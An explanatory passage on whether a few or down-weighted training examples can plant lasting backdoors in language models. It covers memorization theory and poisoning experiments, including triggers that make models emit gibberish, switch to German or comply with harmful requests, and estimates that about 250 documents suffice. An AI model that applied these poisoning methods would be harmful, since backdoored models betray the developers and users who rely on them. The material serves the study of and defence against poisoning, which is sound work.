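# Can Rare or Down-Weighted Training Examples Still Implant Lasting Model Behaviors?

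## What does it mean for a few training examples to implant a behavior?

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, distinguishes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, and targeted poisoning makes it fail on inputs the attacker has picked in advance. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model an unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain cue. Without the cue the model works as before, so ordinary testing can easily miss the problem.

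Large language models learn from text collected across the public web. The AI developer Anthropic points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that ends up in a training set. No developer can read it all, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that detecting poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult". Developers are rarely certain that a suspect text is poisoned. Deleting every suspect text would waste good data, but keeping them all would leave the poisoned ones in, so giving suspect texts less weight in training looks like an easy compromise.

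### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered to teach the model an unwanted behavior. The rest of the training set is clean data. A backdoor is an implanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a feature such as a phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a harmless case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They continued training a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a mixture of clean text and poisoned examples, which linked a certain phrase to a switch from English to German. Afterwards, the model continued English text in English unless the phrase appeared, in which case it switched to German.

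The usual measure of such a backdoor is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the implanted behavior. This number can mislead on its own, since a model that answered everything in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model stayed in English, first on prompts without the trigger and then on prompts with a phrase that only resembled it. A backdoor that scores well on all three measures is both effective and narrow. Some behaviors are hard to classify as simply present or absent. For a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, they compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each successive piece of text is.

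The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset, and the poison share is the fraction of all training data that they make up. These measures can give very different impressions of the same dataset. For example, Souly and colleagues backdoored a model of 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training text. Dilution means lowering the share by adding clean data while the count stays fixed.

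A poisoned example does not have to show the behavior it teaches. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in German using data that contained no German words.

### From a training example to a changed model

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model's prediction fits a training example. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model assigned a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient of that loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss on that example by moving all the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient.

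In practice developers do not take a separate step for every example. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe the common procedure: draw a random batch of examples, compute the gradient of the loss on each, average the gradients and take one step against the average. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. If every example also carries a weight, the update is

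θ ← θ − (η/B) Σ wᵢ gᵢ

where θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the learning rate, B for the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ for the gradient of example i and wᵢ for its weight. The sum runs over the batch. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. (Conventions differ. *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond* (2021) folds the averaging into the weights, so that each of n examples has weight 1/n in ordinary training.)

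Each example thus adds one term, −(η/B) wᵢ gᵢ, to the update, and in plain gradient descent a poisoned example can affect the model only through this term. The gradient gᵢ changes during training. It usually shrinks once the model fits the example, but if the model still gets the example wrong, the gradient tends to stay large and the example produces a sizable step each time it comes up.

Many developers replace the plain update with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) notes that the average of clipped gradients can also go into a more elaborate update rule. With an adaptive optimizer, the step is no longer simply proportional to the example weights, so the arithmetic below holds only for plain gradient descent.

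Developers train a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model trains on billions or trillions of pieces of content over weeks or months and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Together, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are called post-training, and they turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Poisoned data can enter at any stage, since, as NIST observes, developers may also gather instruction data and human feedback from large numbers of people. A few hundred poisoned examples are a tiny share of a pretraining corpus but can be a substantial share of a fine-tuning set.

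### Rarity, weight and clipping

An example can be rare in the data, it can carry a small weight, or the training procedure can clip its gradient. Each of these affects the formula differently, though people often conflate them as ways for an example to "count for less".

Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.01, and a poisoned example has a gradient of length 5.

| Treatment of the poisoned example | What changes in its term | Distance it moves the parameters when it comes up |
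|---|---|---|
| Common in the data, full weight | nothing | 0.0005 |
| Rare in the data, full weight | nothing | 0.0005 |
| Weight of 0.1 | wᵢ | 0.00005 |
| Gradient clipped to length 1 | gᵢ | 0.0001 |
| Weight of 0 | wᵢ | 0 |

Rarity does not change the size of the term. Whether the training set holds ten thousand examples or ten million, the poisoned example comes up once per epoch and, if the model is in the same state, contributes the same term. Dilution adds clean training between one poisoned example and the next. That training may undo the effect, or it may barely change it, for instance because the trigger never occurs in clean text. Finding out which happens takes experiments, because the formula doesn't determine it.

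Down-weighting means giving suspect examples a weight w between 0 and 1 instead of removing them. An example's term scales in direct proportion to its weight, so at w = 0 the term vanishes and the example has no influence. The only difference from removal is that the sum is still divided by 100 when only 99 examples contribute, which makes the step 1% shorter than if the example were removed. Count and weight are also partly interchangeable. Ten copies of an example at weight 0.1 add up, over an epoch, to about as much as one copy at full weight.

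A person or an algorithm has to choose the weight of each training example, usually based on its loss. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes a conflict in this approach. Methods for data with wrong labels favor low-loss examples, because a high loss suggests an error. Methods for unbalanced data favor high-loss examples, because a high loss also suggests a rare but legitimate class. Neither rule works on a dataset with both problems, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the developer needs a small set of trusted examples to judge the others by. The conflict also matters for poisoned data, since a filter that uses only the loss cannot distinguish a poisoned example from an unusual but legitimate one.

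Per-example clipping needs no such judgment, because it caps the length of every gradient before averaging. Abadi and colleagues replace each gradient g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the cap. This leaves gradients shorter than C unchanged and shortens longer ones to length C without changing their direction. In the illustration, where C is 1, clipping the long gradient has the same effect as giving it a weight of 0.2, but the gradient's length determines the weight. Clipping would leave a clean example's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged.

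Much ordinary training also clips gradients, but after averaging them, which Abadi and colleagues say is usually enough outside privacy work. This shortens the whole step without reducing one example's share of it relative to the others. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) gives an example with three one-dimensional gradients: 4, −1 and −1. Their average is 2/3, so the large gradient determines the direction of the step. Capping each gradient at length 1 reduces the 4 to 1, which makes the average −1/3 and reverses the step. Capping the average at 1 would have left it at 2/3. The reversal protects the model if the large gradient came from a poisoned example, but it also makes a legitimate example harder to learn when that example is the only one of its kind.

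### Reciting, memorizing and learning a rule

"The model learned the example" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

A model has memorized a training text verbatim if it can reproduce the text word for word. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *FictionalQA* by giving models the beginning of a training document and checking whether they produced the rest exactly.

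Memorization in the broader sense means that the model gets an example right only because that example was in its training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put this into a formula for models that assign labels:

mem = Pr[correct on the example, trained with it] − Pr[correct on the example, trained without it]

Suppose 90% of models correctly label an odd photograph of a bird when it is in their training set, and 20% do when it is the only picture left out. The score is the difference, 0.7. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. In this sense, memorizing only requires the model to give one right answer that it could not have worked out from the other data, not to recite anything. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a version for language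 models, which compares average accuracy on a text between models trained with that text and models trained without it. Examples that require this kind of learning are common because much natural data has a long tail of many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up much of the data.

The third possibility is that the model learns a rule that carries over to new inputs, which can happen without any recitation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on news articles, blog posts and similar documents about invented events, then asked questions about those events. Training on the documents improved the answers, and the results suggested that the conditions for verbatim memorization may differ from those for learning facts. In the main experiments, the fictional documents made up 5% of the training mixture. At 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorize the wording right away,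 with no visible period of more general learning first. The researchers are cautious about how much the models understood, since some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the style of the fictional data rather than from the individual facts.

A backdoor is a learned rule. Souly and colleagues tested for backdoors with prompts they had kept out of training, so a model that had only memorized the poisoned texts would not have shown the behavior. The model had to connect the trigger with the behavior and apply that connection to text it had never seen. A proof that models memorize single odd examples therefore does not by itself show that a few examples can implant a backdoor. Likewise, a model that cannot recite a poisoned document may still have the backdoor.

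### What counts as lasting

An implanted behavior is lasting if it persists after both further training on clean data and post-training. A backdoor could survive one and not the other, because further clean training may only add more web text in which the trigger never appears, whereas post-training is meant to change how the model responds to people and often includes examples of refusing harmful requests. A backdoor can also survive partially, as when its attack success rate falls from 100% to 40%. Souly and colleagues kept training their German-switching model on clean text and saw the rate decline slowly, but they did not test their pretraining backdoors against realistic post-training.

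## Why do models memorize examples they see only once or a few times?

Neural networks tend to fit almost all of their training data, including examples that look useless. Feldman points out that image and text classifiers typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50–80% of new ones right. The same training methods can reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, when all the labels are random. The network must have memorized those labels, because nothing in a picture predicts a random label.

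Feldman argues that memorizing odd examples improves accuracy on new data if the data has a long tail. This would explain why the most accurate classifiers memorize so much. The traditional view cannot explain it, because it holds that a learner should accept some errors on odd examples to get a simpler model that does better on new data.

### A population with many rare subtypes

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of subtypes. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, but the learning algorithm has no advance information about how common any particular one is. Feldman models this by drawing each subtype's frequency at random from a list of possible values, then rescaling the drawn frequencies to add up to 1.

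Suppose the learner receives n training examples. If the data has a long tail, many subtypes will appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/n of the population, so they will keep appearing in new data, and a learner that memorizes the one label it has seen can label the whole subtype correctly. Others are outliers so rare that the learner may never see them again, and memorizing their labels barely improves accuracy. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example of each, so it has to memorize the outliers too in order to benefit from memorizing the useful examples.

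The argument also applies to memorizing some wrong labels. If a mislabeled picture belongs to a subtype with many other examples, the correct label can be learned from those, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. But if the mislabeled picture is the only one of its subtype, the learner has no evidence against its label, so memorizing it is the best choice as long as most labels are correct.

### What it costs to ignore a rare example

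Feldman's main theorem puts a price on leaving once-seen examples unfitted, meaning that the trained model gets them wrong. For every learning algorithm,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples left unfitted)

Here "error" means the error rate on new data. The price per example is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subtype and E is the average over subtypes. The chance that a subtype appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the two averages therefore gives the average frequency of the subtypes that appeared once. In other words, τ₁ is the share of new data that a learner can expect to get wrong for each once-seen example it leaves unfitted.

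This illustration uses 1,000 training examples from a population with two kinds of subtype. Feldman describes this population for general n, and the arithmetic here is approximate.

| | Rare subtypes | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Number in the population | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of all data | 50% | 50% |
| Expected to appear exactly once | 184 | 500 |
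| Expected to appear exactly twice | 92 | 0.25 |

About 684 subtypes appear once, and only 27% of them are worth memorizing. Their average frequency, τ₁, is (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001) / 684, or about 0.00027. A learner that can't tell which ones are worth memorizing and leaves 500 of them unfitted would add at least 13.5 percentage points to its error. If it could identify the 500 outliers and ignore only those, it would add just 0.05 points.

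The theorem also covers examples seen more than once, with a separate penalty for leaving an example unfitted at each number of appearances. In the illustration, a subtype seen twice is almost certainly one of the rare but useful ones (92 against 0.25), so the penalty rises from 0.00027 to nearly 0.001. A second appearance can turn weak evidence that a pattern will recur into strong evidence. The jump is this sharp only because the illustration has two widely separated kinds of subtype, whereas natural data also has everything in between.

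A more realistic case is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that each unfitted example adds about 0.47/n to the error. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. The best possible error is around 15% for ten equally common classes, and a learner that failed to fit these single examples would have an error about 7 percentage points higher.

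This argument for memorization depends on there being enough subtypes with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that if there are none, a learner loses negligible accuracy by not memorizing, even when a large part of the dataset consists of examples seen only once, because nearly all of those examples are then outliers.

An example's memorization score is how much more accurately a model predicts its label when the example is in the training data than when it is left out. If the rest of the data does not reveal the label, a model can get it right only by memorizing the example, which gives the example a high score. Averaged over examples and datasets, the score equals the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, so a classifier that gets 100% of its training data and 75% of new data right has an average score of about 0.25.

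Any method that limits memorization therefore increases error on long-tailed data, and the increase is larger for small groups. Feldman works through a case with ten classes and 5,000 subtypes in which no memorization score may exceed 0.5. This limit adds about 1.5 points of error with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 points with 10,000. If a dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the limit raises error more than twice as much for the smaller group. Model compression and differential privacy, a formal cap on how much any one example can affect the result, both limit memorization.

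### Experiments on images and text

The theory assumes a distribution of frequencies, so researchers cannot check it directly against a dataset. They can test its predictions, but measuring one example's memorization score requires training many models with the example and many without it. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that takes less computation. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so each example was in the training set of about 70% of the models. The difference in accuracy on an example between the models trained with it and those trained without it estimates its score, and the same models can be used to score every example. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

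About 32% of ImageNet examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang looked through the images and found that the high-scoring ones were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled examples, while the low-scoring ones were much more typical. Memorization mattered far less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class.

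Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples that were memorized lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%. The difference is modest, but it understates how much more useful the memorized examples are than the rest, because the random 32% also contains about a third of them.

More specifically, the theory predicts that a memorized example should help with new examples of the same subtype and do little for anything else. Feldman and Zhang used the same models to estimate how much including each training picture improved accuracy on each test picture. On ImageNet, they found 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set, for which some memorized training picture of the same class raised accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training picture had an effect this large.

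They then removed all the high-influence training pictures from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures that depended on the removed ones, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. This is strong evidence that a single example can matter and that its effect is usually local. However, part of the effect comes from how people collected the data. Pairs of training and test pictures with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. Most pairs had lower influence and contained pictures that looked alike but usually came from different sets of photographs.

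A network can store a memorized example in the layers before its last one. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained just the last layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 examples now had a memorization score above 0.25. The networks still labeled the other memorized pictures correctly when the last layer was retrained without them, because the earlier layers already placed each picture close to others of its class.

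*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. In all three, removing the most memorized examples hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.44 percentage points when the most memorized 30% were removed and by 0.70 when a random 30% were removed. The memorized reviews were also atypical. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of phrases were positive on average, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth.

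To reduce the amount of training needed, Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing an example with a formula. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn in *SoK*, a survey of work on memorization, that these approximations can agree poorly with actual retraining in deep networks. The individual scores are therefore less reliable than those from the image experiments. The accuracy results are more reliable because Zheng and Jiang retrained the models after removing examples, five times for each setting.

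In a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that the theory doesn't distinguish atypical examples from errors. A lobster half hidden by clutter and a crab labeled "lobster" are both hard to learn, but a developer should help the model learn the lobster and correct the label on the crab. They add that memorizing both kinds of example helps only while errors are rare. They also doubt that a related theorem, about datasets made up mostly of items seen once, extends to data where most subgroups have several examples.

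These objections limit the theory but don't refute it. Feldman shows that a learner cannot tell useful examples from useless ones using only the training data and a general idea of how frequencies vary. A developer with more information, such as a small set of trusted labels, may be able to distinguish some of them and avoid part of the penalty.

### What a single exposure leaves in a language model

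Most research on memorization in language models tests whether a model can recite a text, which identifies different data as memorized than scores based on retraining do. Usynin and colleagues point out that recitation tests favor text that occurs many times. Retraining scores tend to fall with repetition, because a model that loses one of ten copies can still learn from the other nine. A famous speech may therefore be easy to extract but have a retraining score near zero, while a fact that appears once may have a high score even though the model cannot recite the sentence it came from.

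Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) ran controlled tests of recitation in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They took partly trained models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and continued training two copies of each on the same data, but added new passages from the web to one copy's data. They measured memorization by giving that copy parts of a passage and counting how many of the following tokens (words or pieces of words) it reproduced exactly.

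In one experiment, each passage appeared once, in the first batch of a 200-step training run. Exact recall peaked 25 to 100 steps later and was shorter with larger batches, as expected when each update averages over more examples. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled at most about 12 tokens, or about 5 when the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so Huang and colleagues concluded that models of this size or smaller were extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage word for word from one exposure.

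Models did reproduce word for word some texts that seemed to occur only once or very rarely in the training data. Huang and colleagues examined such cases by hand and found that 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt. Others were number sequences, combinations of frequent patterns, or variants of more common texts. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports that a version of the model that had not yet been trained on one such text could already produce it.

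*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has memorized a text only once it predicts that text better than a model trained without it ever does. The model trained without the text gets better at predicting it while learning the language in general, then gets worse as it starts to memorize other texts. Comparing against that model's best point keeps ordinary language learning from counting as memorization. Under this definition, memorization never starts earlier or scores higher than it does when the two models are compared at the same stage of training.

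Larger models seem to need fewer exposures. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained existing models further on a set of documents. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized fewer than 1% of the documents exactly, even after up to six passes, whereas those with 70 billion memorized about 5% after one pass. The largest models may have seen the documents before, since their original training data included Wikipedia pages. The biggest model, with 405 billion parameters, could recite over 10% of a set of comparison documents before the experiment began. One more pass can therefore be enough for a large model to recite a document, but the experiment does not show that one exposure in total is enough.

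A model can retain something from a text it fails to recite. Duan et al., in *Uncovering Latent Memories*, found that the probability of memorizing a text grows with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from one copy to ten adds about as much as going from ten to a hundred. They also found that some texts did not appear memorized after the model first saw them but did later in training, without another exposure. Their conference paper, *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, explains that they chose highly complex texts as the most vulnerable kind of data, so these texts are not typical of web text.

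It is still unclear how common such traces are. *Position* (2026) reviews attempts to tell from a Pythia model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. These attempts barely beat random guessing, which suggests that most texts leave no detectable trace on their own. In contrast, *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, a Stanford blog post, argues that every training example leaves a trace, and that earlier examples leave fainter ones than later examples. Both accounts could be right, because a trace too faint to detect in any one text may still show up in a comparison across many.

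The training method also affects how much a model memorizes from one exposure. *Memory Dial* (2026) presents a training method with an adjustable setting that strengthens memorization. On texts that occurred exactly once in the training data, raising the setting from 0 to 0.6 reduced the loss on the later part of each text from 3.42 to 2.94. This result only suggests stronger memorization, because a general change in the model's predictions could also lower the loss. A separate test compared seen with unseen reasoning questions. For Turkish, the same change in the setting raised accuracy by 7.6 points on seen questions and by 0.8 points on unseen ones.

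Repetition may both teach a text more strongly and counteract other training updates that would make the model forget it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced how individual training updates raised or lowered the loss on memorized texts in Pythia. A text's own appearances tended to push the model toward it, while other training data tended to push the model away, especially from heavily repeated texts. A large part of memorization happened very early, before the models had learned to generalize in basic ways. Huang and colleagues had found that later versions of a model memorize new passages better, but they tested how well a model takes in new text, not when it learned the texts it can already recite.

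### From a memorized example to a backdoor

The long-tail theory suggests why a few poisoned examples could work. Suppose several training texts contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, and all of them show the same unusual behavior. These texts look like a rare but real subtype. Clean examples can offset a wrong label in a common subtype, but they can't offset these texts because none of them contain the trigger. A learner that ignored every pattern this rare would also lose accuracy on legitimate rare patterns.

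However, Feldman's theorem gives only the minimum accuracy a model loses, averaged over many possible populations, when it fails to fit examples it saw once. It does not show whether a particular network will fit a particular example, since a network can leave examples unfitted and be less accurate. Language models may often do so, because they see most texts only about once and, in experiments by Huang and colleagues, kept little of a passage after one exposure. Huang and colleagues also caution that the texts language models recite are mostly neither rare nor mislabeled, so results about image labels may not apply to language models.

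Memorizing an example does not necessarily affect the model's behavior on other inputs. In the simplest version of Feldman's model, every member of a subtype is identical, so fitting one fits them all. The full version allows members to differ, so it also assumes that the trained model's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions on the rest of the subtype. Feldman calls this coupling. The weaker the coupling, the smaller the penalty for not fitting an example. Feldman shows that coupling can hold for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example and, under certain conditions, for simple linear classifiers. For deep networks, the argument for coupling rests on their similarity to those methods, and the image experiments support it only for pictures that look alike.

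A backdoor must also work on prompts that may share nothing with the poisoned texts except the trigger. Feldman's theory would cover this case if the network represented all triggered inputs as one subtype, but neither the theorem nor the image experiments address whether it does. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's work and suggests that memorizing rare items can help a model handle new combinations of them. A trigger in an unfamiliar prompt is such a combination, so this finding may also apply to backdoors, although linking a trigger to a behavior is a different task.

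One poisoned text also doesn't determine what the behavior should depend on. A model that memorized the text could fit it equally well by tying the behavior to the trigger, the topic or the exact wording of the whole text. More examples can rule out some of these alternatives, so a backdoor may need more examples than a single memorized label does. This is consistent with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, but the long-tail theory does not predict that number or whether it should grow with the amount of clean data.

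## Does a backdoor depend on the number of poisoned examples or on their share?

In early experiments on poisoning pretraining data, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. If success depends on the share, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write more documents. If it depends on the count, a few hundred documents may be enough for a model of any size. Souly and colleagues tested this in October 2025 and found that success depended almost entirely on the count, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Later experiments mostly agree, but show that the required count differs greatly between behaviors, from tens of examples to about a thousand.

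### 72 models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest used 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal because a 2022 study recommended it for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the recommended amount, which extended the range down to 6 billion tokens and let them vary the amount of clean data while keeping the model size fixed.

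This gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one at random positions, which made 24 set-ups. They trained each set-up with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that this behavior is easy to measure during pretraining, whereas others, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

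The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise above 50 indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise above 200. With 100 documents, no model acquired the backdoor.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the recommended training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on both models, even though the share fell by a factor of about 22. If the larger model had needed the same share as the smaller one, the attacker would have had to supply about 5,400 documents.

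With 500 poisoned documents, the models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training. The curves that Anthropic published for the four sizes rise together between about 25% and 55% of the way through, and the ranges of the repeated runs overlap heavily. The sizes differ more with 250 documents. The 2-billion-parameter model's curve starts to rise at about 45% of training, the 7- and 13-billion models' curves at 55–60%, and the 600-million model's only at about 75%. The smallest model also ended with a perplexity rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. Attack strength was nearly identical across sizes at 500 documents, but less so at 250, which was closer to the minimum needed for the attack to work.

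The same results, plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen so far, show why 100 were too few. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2-billion model after 100 to 200, and the 600-million model after 150 to 250. Larger models may need slightly fewer, but three runs per set-up are not enough to establish this.

In the comparison across sizes, the larger models also had more clean data, so if larger models learn more from each example, this could cancel out a real effect of dilution. The extra runs with half and double the text help separate the effect of model size from that of clean data. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model gave the same result.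 However, these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data.

### Why the share cancels out

The update formula suggests why clean data might make so little difference. In ordinary training, each example in a batch adds −(η/B)g to the parameters, where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and g the example's gradient. Suppose that k of the n examples in a dataset are poisoned. An average batch then contains Bk/n poisoned examples, so the poison's contribution to an average step is proportional to

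(η/B) × (Bk/n) = ηk/n

This depends on the share, k/n, and it shrinks as the developer adds clean data. But one pass through the data takes n/B steps, so the total contribution is proportional to

(n/B) × (ηk/n) = kη/B

Adding clean data weakens the poison in the average training step but increases the number of steps in the same proportion, so the size of the dataset cancels out.

In the earlier illustration, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, a poisoned example moved the parameters by 0.0005. If 250 such examples all move the parameters in the same direction, the total change is 0.125, whether the dataset has ten thousand examples or ten million.

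The argument assumes that clean data does not counteract the backdoor. Clean examples also move the parameters, and their total movement grows with the size of the dataset. They leave the backdoor intact only if their gradients have little effect on the link between the trigger and the behavior. That is plausible when the trigger never occurs in clean text, but much less so when clean examples pair the trigger, or something close to it, with normal behavior.

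The batch size and learning rate also have to stay the same. Doubling the batch size halves the contribution, so in the illustration the 250 examples would move the parameters by only 0.0625. Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect, and Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. If a developer computes each step from the whole dataset, B equals n and each pass contributes kη/n, so under the formula success depends on the share again. But developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

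Souly and colleagues report batch sizes for most of their smaller experiments: 1,024 for the Pythia models, 32 for Llama and 1 for the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5. They give none for the 72 models trained from scratch. Developers often use larger batches for larger models. If the researchers did too, the formula would predict that the larger models needed more poisoned documents. The constant count would then mean that the larger models learned more from each poisoned document.

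### Changing the mixture halfway through pretraining

Training models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues used partly trained ones to test a wider range of mixtures. For the switch from English to German, they started from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model about halfway through its original training, after 71,000 batches. They put poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and varied the share of poisoned examples in those batches.

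Across shares from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. Models trained at lower shares had seen more clean data by the time they reached a given count, but this made little difference. Switching to German is a more specific change in output than producing gibberish, so the result is not limited to backdoors that break the model.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether clean training beforehand makes a model harder to poison. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches and trained each version on only poisoned examples, at the same learning rate. The backdoor reached a high success rate in all three versions after four batches, even though the last had seen about four times as much clean data as the first. With the original learning rate for each stage, the number of batches needed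 stayed roughly the same, although the results for the earliest version were noisier.

The share of poisoned examples within each poisoned batch did matter, because the model needed to see more of them to learn the behavior when that share was higher. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. If ten poisoned examples arrive in ten different batches, the model takes ten steps and computes each gradient after the previous step has changed the parameters. If they arrive in one batch, the model takes a single step, and the ten gradients may be largely redundant because they are all computed from the same parameters.

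The kη/B argument does not account for this effect because it adds up the contributions, which gives the same total in both cases. Another possible explanation is that adaptive optimizers and gradient clipping limit how far the parameters can move in one step, so 500 poisoned examples in a batch do not move them 500 times as far as one does. Souly and colleagues tested neither explanation. They expect crowding to matter little in real attacks, because poisoned documents scattered through a huge corpus would rarely land in the same batch.

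### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

The amount of clean data varied much more in the fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The training set contained poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger that were answered with refusals, and ordinary harmless instructions. The model saw each example once, in batches of 32, and the researchers ran every set-up five times.

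When the amount of clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoored models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger, and usually refused those with a phrase that only resembled it. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, refused all of those without it, and refused 93% of those with a similar phrase.

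To describe the pattern, the researchers used a program that searches through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. With no poisoned examples, 0.86^β equals 1 and the predicted rate is 0.86/n, which is close to zero. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks toward zero, so n to that power approaches 1 and the predicted rate approaches 86%.

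Setting the rate to 0.8 and solving for β gives the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success:

β = ln[ln(0.86/0.8) / ln n] / ln 0.86

For n = 1,000 the answer is about 30, and for n = 100,000 it is about 34. A hundredfold increase in the dataset thus adds about four poisoned examples, while the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. If the required share had stayed at 3%, the larger dataset would have needed 3,000. The formula also gives these success rates for smaller and larger counts:

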